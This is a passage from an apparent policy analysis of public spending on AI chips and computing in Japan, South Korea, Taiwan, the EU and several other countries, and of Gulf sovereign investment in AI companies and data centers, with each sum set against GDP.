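Rapidus is a much riskier bet. Japan is paying this young company to develop 2-nanometer chips in Chitose, Hokkaido, and to start mass production in the second half of fiscal 2027. Industry minister Ryosei Akazawa called it "a national endeavor that cannot afford to fail" in METI's *Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)* (2025).

Reports of the company's public funding differ, mainly because some include equity:

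| Support | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Research contracts to fiscal 2025 | About ¥1.72 trillion | ¥1.72 trillion |
| Research contracts, fiscal 2026 | ¥631.5 billion | ¥2.35 trillion |
| State equity, February 2026 | ¥100 billion | ¥2.45 trillion |
| State equity, June 2026 | ¥150 billion | ¥2.60 trillion |
| Research contracts planned for fiscal 2027 | About ¥300 billion | ¥2.90 trillion |
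| Further state equity planned to fiscal 2029 | ¥400 billion | ¥3.30 trillion |

The third total matches The Nation's *Japan adds 631.5bn yen more to support Rapidus 2nm chip production*, and the fourth matches TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026). The ¥2.6 trillion is about $17 billion, more than twice Intel's CHIPS Act grant for its commercial plants. TechNews describes the money as already provided, but The Nation gives its total as a maximum, and Rapidus has to do the research to receive the money. The ¥250 billion of equity has been paid.

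The last row comes from Tuoi Tre News' *Japan govt to invest 400bn yen more in Rapidus* (2026), which explains that more equity would make it easier for Rapidus to borrow. METI wants the first ¥150 billion of the new equity to come from the Fiscal Investment and Loan Program, which funds projects expected to earn the government a return. The ministry argues that a return is becoming more likely as mass production approaches.

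Private investors have been much more cautious. In February 2026, 32 companies invested ¥167.6 billion in Rapidus, according to Adnkronos' *Rapidus Gets 267.6 B. Yen in Public, Private Funds* (2026). That is 6 percent of the total committed to the company by June. The government wants private shareholders to provide around ¥1 trillion, and three large banks plan to lend about ¥2 trillion more. But the state would guarantee around 80 percent of the loans, according to *Industry Ministry to Invest Additional 150 B. Yen in Rapidus*, so the banks would risk only about ¥400 billion.

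The guarantee would cover ¥1.6 trillion. At the 8 percent rate used for American chip loans, it would cost the public ¥128 billion, but that rate is probably too low for a company that has never sold chips in volume. If lenders lost a third of their money, the government would owe more than ¥500 billion.

A future share deal could also inflate the total if it were counted as new spending. NEDO owns the Chitose factory because it paid for the building and equipment through research contracts. The government plans to give these assets to Rapidus in return for shares, which TrendForce values at several hundred billion yen. As with Intel's shares, the exchange would not add to state spending.

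METI estimates that the 2-nanometer project will cost more than ¥4 trillion in total, and the next generation at least another ¥3 trillion. The electronics industry association JEITA reports in *国際競争力強化を実現するための半導体戦略 2026 年版* (2026) that Rapidus has made 2-nanometer prototypes. Mass production is harder because Rapidus can offer customers a competitive price only if enough of the chips on each wafer work.

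Finding customers may be as big a problem for Rapidus as engineering. *〈政府出資は4000億円へ〉国の強力支援を正当化する｢究極の顧客｣､ラピダスが挑む2ナノ半導体量産化という高い山* (横山, 2026) describes high barriers to raising money and finding buyers. METI is trying to create demand by funding a ¥131 billion design center, where companies can use expensive design software and ready-made circuits tested on Rapidus's process. Designing a single leading-edge chip can cost tens of billions of yen, so the center could attract companies that would otherwise never try.

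Rapidus has so far added nothing to the supply of AI chips. It plans to begin advanced packaging only in fiscal 2028, according to Argus Media, and its processors would still need HBM from one of the three existing suppliers. Its production would then increase the global chip supply only if it used manufacturing equipment that its rivals would not otherwise have used. The subsidies are easier to justify as insurance, because a working 2-nanometer plant in Hokkaido would be valuable if a war stopped production in Taiwan, though it would replace only a small part of TSMC's output.

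### Japanese AI models

Japan spends much less on AI models than on chips, but the gap is shrinking. Since February 2024, a METI program called GENIAC has helped companies pay for the computing they need to train models. It covers half the cost for large companies and two thirds for small ones and start-ups, usually for six months. One company trained a 100-billion-parameter model that performed better in Japanese than GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

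The fiscal 2026 budget added ¥387.3 billion ($2.5 billion) for a Japanese model that can work with text, images, video and sensor data. The model is meant as a basis for robots, factory control and self-driving vehicles. The developers' first goal is to match the open models that Japanese companies already use, so METI is not trying to overtake the leading American labs.

This money belongs in the narrow count. It equals 0.06 percent of GDP, about a seventh of the Manhattan Project's share and six times the share the United States obligates each year through contracts that mention AI. If the developers spent four fifths of it on chips at $20,000 each, they could buy about 100,000 H100-equivalents. Berg and Ho's Apollo-scale project would have 170 times as many.

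### South Korea's credits, fund and GPUs

South Korea supports its chipmakers mainly through the tax system. In February 2025 the National Assembly raised the credit for large chip companies from 15 to 20 percent of qualifying investment. The credit makes it cheaper to build HBM capacity in South Korea, but Samsung and SK hynix would expand during a memory shortage anyway. It also does little to spread geographical risk, since most of the world's HBM already comes from South Korean companies.

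The largest headline sum is the National Growth Fund, which the government launched in December 2025 to invest 150 trillion won ($105 billion) over five years. At 30 trillion won a year, it would equal 1.1 percent of South Korea's GDP, more than the Apollo program's peak share. Much less than that is public spending on AI:

- Half of the money is due to come from banks, pension funds and companies. The other half comes from bonds that the government guarantees.
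- The original plan assigned about 30 trillion won to AI and 21 trillion to chips, roughly a third of the fund. Batteries, vehicles, medicines and other industries share the rest.
- Two thirds of the fund is for cheap loans and infrastructure finance, which borrowers should mostly repay.

The public half of the AI and chip money comes to about 5 trillion won a year, or 0.19 percent of GDP. If it takes the same forms as the rest of the fund, and loans and infrastructure finance cost the public 8 percent of their value, the public cost falls to about 2 trillion won a year, or 0.07 percent of GDP. The middle count would include this cost only as the fund completes its investments. South Korea has also pledged more than three times the fund's full size to projects in the United States.

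The ordinary budget is a better sign of the government's commitment. For 2026 President Lee Jae-myung proposed 10.1 trillion won ($7.1 billion) for AI, triple the 2025 amount. This is 0.38 percent of GDP, almost exactly the same share as the Manhattan Project. The Assembly cut some AI programs before passing the budget in December 2025, so the enacted figure was probably a little lower.

Lee's proposal resembles the Manhattan Project only in percentage terms. It allotted 2.6 trillion won to spreading AI through industry, daily life and public services, and the other 7.5 trillion to training people and building infrastructure. None of this concentrates the country's resources on one project. In dollars, the whole proposal is about 6 percent of what a Manhattan-scale program would cost the United States each year.

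South Korea's government is also buying GPUs, the most common AI accelerators. An extra budget in 2025 provided about 1.46 trillion won ($1 billion) for some 13,000 of them, which domestic cloud companies host for researchers and start-ups. Most are Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so together they have the computing power of nearly 30,000 H100s.

In October 2025, Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 GPUs to South Korea. Up to 50,000 were for the government's program, and the rest were for Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver. Counting the whole order as government spending would overstate the public share about fivefold. The purchases support domestic AI but don't add to the world's supply of GPUs, because each one sent to South Korea leaves one fewer for other buyers until Nvidia's suppliers can make more.

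### Why Taiwan spends so little

Taiwan has the most important AI chip factories in the world but offers some of the smallest incentives. Since 2023, large companies that invest heavily in research have been able to claim tax credits worth 25 percent of their spending on advanced research and 5 percent of their spending on advanced equipment. Together the credits can't exceed half of a company's income tax for the year. The equipment credit is a quarter of South Korea's rate and a seventh of the US rate.

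TSMC doesn't need more subsidies to expand. It spent about $41 billion on plants and equipment in 2025, more than twice what Japan has committed to Rapidus over five years, and could fund this from its operating cash flow. Even if all of it had gone on qualifying equipment in Taiwan, the 5 percent credit would have saved the company only about $2 billion. A larger subsidy would mostly pay TSMC for plants it already had good reason to build. When customers are competing for its output, reliable electricity, water, land and engineers are likely to matter more than cash.

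Taiwan does pay directly for technology it lacks. The economics ministry approved NT$4.7 billion ($149 million) for a three-year Micron project to develop HBM, according to Tom's Hardware, which puts Micron's total subsidies since 2021 at nearly NT$10 billion. The grant covers 40 percent of the project's cost. Taiwan dominates advanced processors but has relied on foreign companies for the best memory, according to the same article. The grant pays for research, so it can affect supply only if Micron later builds the capacity to use the results.

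Taiwan's government hopes its Ten New AI Infrastructure Projects will generate NT$15 trillion in economic output by 2040. This headline figure is about five times the central government's annual budget, and it doesn't belong even in the broad count because it is a target for output rather than spending.

The program includes public computing, help for businesses that adopt AI, and research on robots, quantum computing and chips that communicate with light. Private companies also provide some of the computing that the government wants. In May 2025 Nvidia and Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, announced a supercomputer with 10,000 Blackwell chips for researchers and companies in Taiwan. A Foxconn subsidiary would provide the machine, and the government's science council would be one of its users.

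Taiwan's support for chipmaking also works against Japanese and US efforts to limit the damage a war or blockade would do to their chip supply. Japan and the United States pay TSMC to build factories outside Taiwan, while Taiwan's credits reward the company for keeping its newest technology at home. Many Taiwanese believe the world's dependence on the island's factories helps to protect it.

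## The EU's AI gigafactories and other publicly funded computing

Japan, South Korea and Taiwan mostly subsidize chip factories. The European Union has few plants that can make advanced processors, so its largest AI plan is to help companies build data centers and fill them with imported chips. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen launched this plan, called InvestAI, in Paris on February 11, 2025, three weeks after the Stargate announcement and the release of DeepSeek's R1 model. InvestAI aims to mobilize €200 billion, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", data centers meant for training the most complex models (European Commission, *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment*, 2025).

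Spread over five years, €200 billion would be €40 billion a year, or about 0.22 percent of EU GDP. That is more than half the Manhattan Project's share of GDP, but very little of the €200 billion is public money.

### Where the €200 billion would come from

The EU AI Champions Initiative, a group of companies and investors, had pledged €150 billion. Von der Leyen offered to add €50 billion, including the €20 billion for gigafactories. The Commission planned to take its own contribution from existing programs, such as its research fund, and use it to absorb some of the risk for other investors. The €50 billion therefore also mixed EU, national and private money. In December 2025, the European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender, agreed to help gigafactory bidders prepare projects that it might finance, but it did not commit a particular sum.

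Only the gigafactories have a detailed breakdown. By July 2026 the plan had grown from €20 billion for four sites to €30 billion for up to seven.

| Source | Amount | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU budget to 2027 | €1 billion | Committed |
| National governments, first phase | At least €1 billion | Some still completing their budgets |
| EU budget from 2028 | €4 billion | Depends on a budget that governments haven't agreed |
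| National governments, second phase | At least €4 billion | Depends on the EU's share |
| Private investors | €20 billion | Hoped for |

The EU amounts follow from the limits for each site listed in the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026). Four medium-sized sites can each receive up to €100 million in the first phase and €400 million in the second. Three large sites can each receive up to twice those amounts.

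If governments pay the full €10 billion over eight years, the cost will be €1.25 billion a year, or 0.007 percent of EU GDP. The Manhattan Project's peak share of US GDP was almost sixty times as large. None of the €10 billion belongs in the narrow count yet, because no consortium has won a contract.

### The smaller AI factories

The EU already has a network of AI factories, which combine public supercomputers with staff who help companies use them. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), a partnership between the EU and participating countries, runs the program. According to EuroHPC JU slides, the investment is €2.6 billion for 19 AI factories in 16 countries. There are also 13 "antennas", which are support centers linked to an AI factory elsewhere. Start-ups and small companies get help for free.

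The largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. It was among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers in November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). A second machine of its class, Alice Recoque in France, is due in 2027.

The AI factories belong in the narrow count. Even if governments spent the whole €2.6 billion in one year, that would equal 0.014 percent of EU GDP.

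Gigafactories are much larger and work differently. A private consortium raises the money, builds the data center and sells computing time, and governments are among its customers.

### Two years from announcement to selection

In April 2025 the Commission invited companies to submit nonbinding expressions of interest. It received 76, and the respondents together proposed to buy at least 3 million chips. In September 2025 von der Leyen called the response "overwhelming".

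EuroHPC then needed legal authority to support gigafactories. EU ministers backed a change to its founding law in December, when the goal was up to five sites, according to DZS's *Outcomes of the EU Competitiveness Council in December*. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the European Union, 2026) made the change law on January 16. The official call for bids opened on July 30, with a deadline of November 12.

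Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported in October that the Commission had received no bids and had extended that deadline to December 3. The lack of bids is weak evidence of low interest, since companies often submit large bids at the last moment. In November EuroHPC gave bidders for the medium-sized sites until February 4, 2027. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that governments needed time to complete their budgets. Eighteen countries have signed the joint purchasing agreement, but each has to finance its share of any site on its territory.

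Portugal is offering up to €200 million for computing time at a site in Sines, and EuroHPC would match that amount (The Portugal Brief, *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid*, 2026). Nokia, the telecom operator Telia and three other companies formed a consortium in November to bid for an AI gigafactory (Stan, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, 2026). It would be spread over sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden (Evertiq, *Nokia joins consortium planning AI gigafactory across the Nordics and Baltics*, 2026).

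Bids for the large sites were due on December 3. EuroHPC plans to select winners in early 2027, and they should begin operating within 18 months, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) gives mid-2028 as the target. The medium-sized sites will probably open later, since their bids aren't due until February.

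### What governments pay for

The 2026 regulation let the EU either help pay for a gigafactory's computing equipment or promise to buy time on it. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the tender uses purchase commitments, so the consortium has to finance construction itself. This protects taxpayers if a site never opens, but public money arrives only after private investors have taken the main risk.

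The EU's commitment can't exceed 17 percent of the cost of the computing infrastructure, and national governments must at least match it. If the infrastructure costs €3 billion, the EU can commit up to €510 million. With equal national funding, the public share is €1.02 billion, or 34 percent, and the consortium has to recover the other €1.98 billion from other customers. It also has to recover the cost of land, buildings and power connections, so the public share of the whole project is less than 34 percent.

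The cap also makes the full €5 billion of EU money hard to reach. To receive all of it at 17 percent, the seven sites would need €29.4 billion of computing equipment, almost the entire €30 billion headline figure.

In return, governments get computing time to distribute. Public bodies and certain small and growing companies can use it for free, according to a summary of the regulation by the legislation tracker BILL.

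Deutsche Telekom, a potential bidder, has criticized the terms. Its chief executive, Tim Höttges, said in November that public purchases would fill at most 10 to 15 percent of a site, while the operator would have to reserve 60 percent for the public sector. On those figures, at least 45 percent of the capacity could be reserved without a guaranteed buyer. According to Bernhard's *Ausverkauft*, Höttges said investors would not finance this. He has an interest in better terms, but the problem is real, because a lender will care more about guaranteed revenue than about the public share of equipment costs.

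Bidders can also fill their sites with American customers, because the tender allows large cloud companies to act as anchor customers. Open Future points out that the EU wants to depend less on these companies. Without them, however, a gigafactory might not find enough customers to pay for itself.

### A gigafactory and a Texas data center

Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) puts the minimum size in the second phase at 75,000 advanced chips for a medium-sized site and 100,000 for a large one. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform describes these figures as three and four times the capacity of Europe's leading AI factory, which implies that the factory has about 25,000 chips. In the first phase, medium-sized sites need only match that number, and large ones are expected to reach up to twice as many. The money committed so far would therefore support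 about 250,000 chips across all seven sites, compared with 600,000 if the second phase goes ahead.

SoftBank's Milam data center in Texas, one of the Stargate sites, is a useful comparison. The table assumes that each gigafactory chip has the computing power of 2.5 H100s, as Nvidia's Blackwell chips do.

| | Large EU gigafactory, second phase | Milam, Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated cost | At least $4.6–5.7 billion | $32.5 billion |
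| Computing capacity | 250,000 H100-equivalents | 2.5 million H100-equivalents |
| Status | Bidding | Under construction in July 2026 |

Milam would have ten times the computing capacity of a large gigafactory. Some of this gap may come from newer chips, which European operators could also buy. Even with chips twice as powerful, a large gigafactory would have a fifth of Milam's capacity. All seven gigafactories together would have 1.5 million H100-equivalents under the Blackwell assumption, less than Milam alone and about an eleventh of Berg and Ho's Apollo-scale project.

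Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, reports that the gigafactories would more than double the EU's AI computing capacity. But most of the chips will come from American companies, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to secure access to them.

### The European Chips Act

The EU tried to reduce its dependence on foreign chips before it planned gigafactories. The Commission proposed the European Chips Act in 2022 to raise the EU's share of the world chip market from about 10 percent to 20 percent by 2030.

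The European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, concluded in *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025) that the act was very unlikely to be enough to raise the EU's share to 20 percent. The Commission itself forecast that the share would rise only from 9.8 percent in 2022 to 11.7 percent in 2030, according to EUbusiness' summary of the audit. Europe would build more factories, but other regions would too. To reach 20 percent, the EU would have had to roughly quadruple its capacity.

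The auditors also found that the Commission managed only about €4.5 billion, or 5 percent, of the estimated €86 billion total, according to Belga News Agency's *EU's microchip strategy "needs urgent reality check", says Court of Auditors*. The rest depended on national governments and companies. The auditors warned that the failure of a single large project could set back the whole industry. Three months later, Intel canceled its planned factory in Magdeburg, for which Germany had offered €9.9 billion.

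Even the projects that go ahead will supply few AI chips. The largest remaining subsidy, €5 billion from Germany, supports a TSMC joint venture in Dresden that will make the same older generations of chips as the company's first Kumamoto plant, mainly for cars and industry. Applying the 59 percent AI share from American chip grants to Europe would greatly overstate the AI portion of these subsidies, and the middle count should include almost none of this money.

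In June 2026, the Commission proposed a replacement, Chips Act 2.0, which puts more emphasis on creating demand for European chips, for example through public procurement. The Commission hopes for €120 billion in public and private investment, according to Bits&Chips' *EU Chips Act 2.0 draft drops front-end manufacturing priority*, but it has not said how much the EU would contribute. Pierre Chastanet, a Commission official who works on chips, expects money to be "scarcer" than under the first act, as quoted in Science Business' *Chips Act 2.0 hits right notes*. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2026) wants at least €20 billion for chips in the EU's 2028–2034 budget. Even €20 billion would be only 0.015 percent of EU GDP a year. The European Parliament and national governments still have to approve the law.

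### France, Britain, Canada and India

France made the largest national announcement. In February 2025 President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of AI investment and compared it to Stargate, adjusted for the size of the country. Most of the money was private and foreign, including €30 to €50 billion from the United Arab Emirates and €20 billion from the Canadian investment company Brookfield. According to Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories*, France planned to put €100 million into the gigafactories, which is less than a thousandth of Macron's total.

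The British, Canadian and Indian programs are smaller, but more of the announced money is public.

| Country | Public money | Period | Annual share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £2 billion for its AI action plan | Four years | About 0.02% |
| Canada | C$2 billion for computing | Five years | About 0.01% |
| India | ₹104 billion ($1.25 billion) for the IndiaAI Mission | Five years | About 0.006% |

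Britain wants to expand its public AI computing twentyfold by 2030. Its largest AI supercomputer in 2025, Isambard-AI in Bristol, had 5,448 Nvidia chips. Such plans are not always carried out. In August 2024 a new government dropped £1.3 billion of computing projects, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh, saying its predecessor had promised them without providing the money. It revived the Edinburgh project in June 2025, with up to £750 million.

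Canada divided its C$2 billion into up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers, C$700 million to help companies build data centers, and C$300 million to help smaller businesses pay for computing. India spends less than half of its program on computing. In India, private companies own the chips and the government pays up to 40 percent of approved users' costs, similar to a Chinese computing voucher. This arrangement had given researchers and start-ups access to about 38,000 chips by late 2025.

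### Does public money attract private investment?

The EU expects each euro of public money to bring in two from private investors. The reasoning is that a data center's main risk is a lack of customers, so a government's promise to buy part of the output makes it easier to borrow for the rest. Telekom's experience supports the claim about customers. Ferri Abolhassan, who runs its IT services business, said money, land and even power were available, but everyone who offered them asked whether the company could fill its data center.

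Private investment can also go ahead without the EU's help. Telekom spent about €1 billion on a data center in Munich, which opened in February 2026, and had sold all of the center's capacity by November. It is now spending almost €250 million more to double the number of chips. Bavaria's premier, Markus Söder, praised the project as an investment without state money, according to Bayerische Staatszeitung. If a gigafactory attracts customers and capital that would otherwise have gone to sites like this one, it adds less computing than its size suggests.

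So far, the evidence that the gigafactory program attracts new capital consists mostly of plans. The 76 expressions of interest did not commit anyone to invest, and a consortium that submits a bid can still fail to raise the money. The Chips Act has a longer record, and AENEAS's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026) credits it with helping to mobilize more than €52 billion. But that figure doesn't show the ratio of public to private investment, because it combines the two, or what companies would have spent without the act.

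Some of the money counted as private investment in the gigafactories may also come from companies that are partly state-owned. The Swedish state is Telia's largest shareholder, with about 40 percent, and the German government and its development bank own more than a quarter of Deutsche Telekom. The companies' investments would still be commercial decisions, but counting them as purely private would overstate how much non-government capital the program attracts.

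## Gulf sovereign wealth investments in AI

The Gulf states invest heavily in foreign AI companies and data centers. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), for instance, promised more than a quarter of the AI investment that France announced in 2025. Gulf states also fund computing at home, the only one of these investments that gives them chips on their own territory, though their access to those chips depends on American export rules.

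### Who owns and directs the money

| Investor | Owners | Who directs it | Role in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX (UAE) | Founded by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, and G42 | Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, chairman | Buys shares and data centers, mostly abroad |
| G42 (UAE) | Controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon, with Microsoft among the minority owners | Sheikh Tahnoon | Builds computing in the UAE |
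| Public Investment Fund, PIF (Saudi Arabia) | The Saudi state | Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, chairman | Owns 51 percent of Humain |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | PIF and the state oil company Aramco | The crown prince, chairman | Builds data centers and owns SpaceX shares |
| Qatar Investment Authority, QIA | The Qatari state | A board that the emir appoints | Buys minority stakes in AI companies |

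Sheikh Tahnoon is also the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Because he holds all these posts, outsiders can't easily tell commercial decisions from government ones. Abu Dhabi conceived MGX in 2023, shortly after ChatGPT's release, and wants it to manage more than $100 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026).

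### Shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

MGX owns stakes in all three companies. The table lists the main funding rounds with Gulf investors. The 2026 dates and totals come from Ya Libnan's *UAE's MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026), and the details of Humain's purchase come from Fortune (2026).

| Round | Total raised | Gulf investors | Their own share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2024 | $6.6 billion | MGX | Not public |
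| xAI, December 2024 | $6 billion | QIA and others | Not public |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | $40 billion | MGX | Not public |
| xAI, January 2026 | $20 billion | MGX and Humain | Humain: $3 billion |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $30 billion | MGX, as a co-leader | Hundreds of millions under discussion |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $122 billion | MGX, as a co-leader | Not public |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $65 billion | MGX | Not public |

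An investor can co-lead a round while supplying only a small share of the money. The only figure for MGX's share comes from Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026), which described unfinished talks. If MGX paid $500 million, it supplied less than 2 percent of that round. The four rounds of 2026 raised $237 billion in total. Semafor reports that MGX aims to complete about $10 billion of deals a year. Even if it spent all of that on the four rounds, it would have supplied about 4 percent of the money.

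The stakes have risen in value so far. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that MGX had an unrealized gain of about $20 billion on its Anthropic stake after Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. This gain does not count as state spending, for the same reason that the rise in Intel's share price did not.

MGX also now raises money from outside the UAE. In July 2026, it closed a $49 billion fund with investors from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe (Nagraj, 2026, *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund*). MGX has not published Abu Dhabi's share of the fund, so the $49 billion belongs only in the broad count.

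Humain's $3 billion stake in xAI became a stake in SpaceX when xAI and SpaceX merged. The purchase cost more than the $2.6 billion in cash that Aramco agreed to put into Humain during 2026 for a 49 percent stake. Aramco's payment only moves money between state-owned companies, so it shouldn't be added to the value of the investments Humain makes with it.

### Data centers abroad

MGX and its partners have bought the American company Aligned Data Centers and committed another $5 billion to expand it. In France, MGX, the state bank Bpifrance and the AI developer Mistral plan a campus of up to 3 gigawatts, to which Mistral would have priority access. Varghese describes both projects but does not give MGX's share of either.

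MGX was also a founding investor in the American Stargate venture, but it has not said how much it has paid in. The UAE has promised to pay for American data centers in exchange for chips. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in a statement that AI Spectrum India reproduced that the company would match in the United States what it builds at home. The first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi should cost $30 billion, so matching it dollar for dollar would cost another $30 billion in the United States, and matching the full 5 gigawatts would cost about $150 billion.

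### Waiting for American chips

The United States and the UAE agreed on a framework for chip exports in May 2025. It reportedly allowed the UAE to import 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth for G42, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. At 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, the full quota would equal 1.25 million H100-equivalents a year, close to the 1.4 million that China's computing network added in the year to June 2026. But four fifths of the chips would go to other companies, mainly American ones running their own data centers in the UAE.

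The US approved chip exports to the Gulf in stages. The first licenses excluded G42, EnterpriseAM reported. In November 2025 the Trump administration authorized a combined 70,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for G42 and Humain, according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026). That is about 175,000 H100-equivalents, or 1 percent of Berg and Ho's Apollo-scale project. The first advanced chips reached the UAE in May 2026, a year after the framework, according to the country's ambassador (The National, *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips*, 2026).

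In July 2026 the Commerce Department let the Emirati government and approved companies import AI chips without a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) notes that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure. Washington kept some leverage. According to the law firm Steptoe, G42's approval expires on April 6, 2027 unless the department extends it, and MGX still needs licenses, though the department will view its applications favorably.

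Saudi Arabia did not get the same status. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to the Emirati exemption because technology might leak to China and because Sheikh Tahnoon has a 49 percent stake in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company.

### Stargate UAE

Presidents Trump and Mohamed bin Zayed unveiled a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. G42 leads the project, and Stargate UAE is its first gigawatt. In mid-November 2026, the first 200 megawatts were still "supposed to be live this year", so less than 4 percent of the planned capacity was running.

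The $30 billion cost of the first gigawatt equals 5.6 percent of the UAE's GDP of about $540 billion. If construction takes three years, that is 1.9 percent a year, more than four times the Manhattan Project's share. But the developers have not disclosed how much G42, its lenders and its American partners are each paying, so the $30 billion belongs in the broad count. The state may pay more of the cost of electricity. At full size, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

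### What Humain has built

Humain has deployed its first 18,000 GB300 chips, or about 45,000 H100-equivalents. In October 2026 it announced up to 84 megawatts more, starting in the fourth quarter. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) puts this at about 27,000 chips. An unnamed American customer will use 50 of those megawatts, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

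Humain and its partner DataVolt have begun building the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus at Oxagon, on the Red Sea coast, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). A second 100-megawatt site, in Riyadh, was still at the tender stage in October.

Humain's larger target is 3 gigawatts by 2030, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026). At Stargate UAE's cost per gigawatt, that would take $90 billion. Humain's known funding is far smaller, excluding whatever PIF has contributed. Aramco put in $2.6 billion in cash, and in November a state infrastructure fund agreed to lend up to $667 million. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), up to $293 million of the lending is for chips that would use about 25 megawatts, and up to $373 million is for substations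 and power lines that could serve a gigawatt. The grid connections could therefore support forty times as much computing as the chip loan covers. This makes sense if power takes longer to arrange than chips, but most of the cost would still have to be funded later.

Qatar started later. In December 2025, Qai, the AI subsidiary of the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), and the investment company Brookfield announced a $20 billion joint venture for data centers in Qatar and elsewhere. QIA's share of that sum isn't public.

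### The trillion-dollar pledges

In March 2025 the UAE pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, an average of $140 billion a year, or 26 percent of Emirati GDP. The pledge covers energy and manufacturing as well as AI, and the UAE has not published a breakdown. As a rough check, if MGX met its goal of $10 billion a year for a decade and spent everything in the United States, the total would be $100 billion, or 7 percent of the pledge. Matching the whole Abu Dhabi campus would cost about 11 percent of the pledge. These estimates may overlap, because MGX might pay for some of the matching.

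In its notice on the July export rule, the American government valued existing Emirati direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion. The UAE could approach its $1.4 trillion pledge with much less new money than that figure suggests if officials count what it already owns, or money it reinvests when it sells an asset.

Saudi Arabia promised $600 billion over four years in early 2025, and the crown prince said that November that it would be almost $1 trillion. The higher figure exceeds PIF's total assets, which were about $900 billion at the end of 2024. The deals that the White House announced in May 2025 included nearly $142 billion in arms purchases, which are not investments. The clearest AI item was DataVolt's plan to invest $20 billion in American data centers and energy, which is 3 percent of the original pledge. Humain's $3 billion investment in xAI is another half a percent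 of that pledge.

Only a small part of each pledge clearly concerns AI, and an even smaller part is documented as paid. Neither pledge has a published payment schedule. A Gulf government that fell short would face no legal penalty, but it would risk American goodwill, which matters a great deal to a country waiting for chips. The broad count should include only the part of each pledge that a government assigns to AI.

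### War and tighter budgets in 2026

The war with Iran began in February 2026. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target.

Emirati officials are redesigning the campus, six people familiar with the plans told Reuters. The first gigawatt of capacity would stay at the current site, near an air base that hosts American troops, with more protection against drones and missiles. The rest would probably be spread across the country, partly underground. G42 says work is going as planned. The redesign will presumably raise the cost per gigawatt, and it makes the project less useful for training one very large model, which is easiest with all the chips in one place.

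Investment abroad continued after the fighting started, with MGX joining the OpenAI and Anthropic rounds of March and May. MGX's search for outside investors appears to predate the war, since its board had already noted new commitments from international investors in February, according to Sharjah 24 (2026).

Saudi Arabia's money was already tight before the war. Its 2026 budget, approved in December 2025, included a planned deficit of 165 billion riyals ($44 billion), and PIF had been scaling back Neom, the new city that includes Oxagon. Humain made its deal with Aramco in October 2025 and signed a first, nonbinding agreement with the infrastructure fund in January. In September it was trying to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. It looks like Humain's main owner can't or won't pay for everything, and the war is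 at most part of the reason. The war's effect on oil income is harder to judge, because fighting in the Gulf can raise the oil price while reducing exports.

### Mobilization or portfolio?

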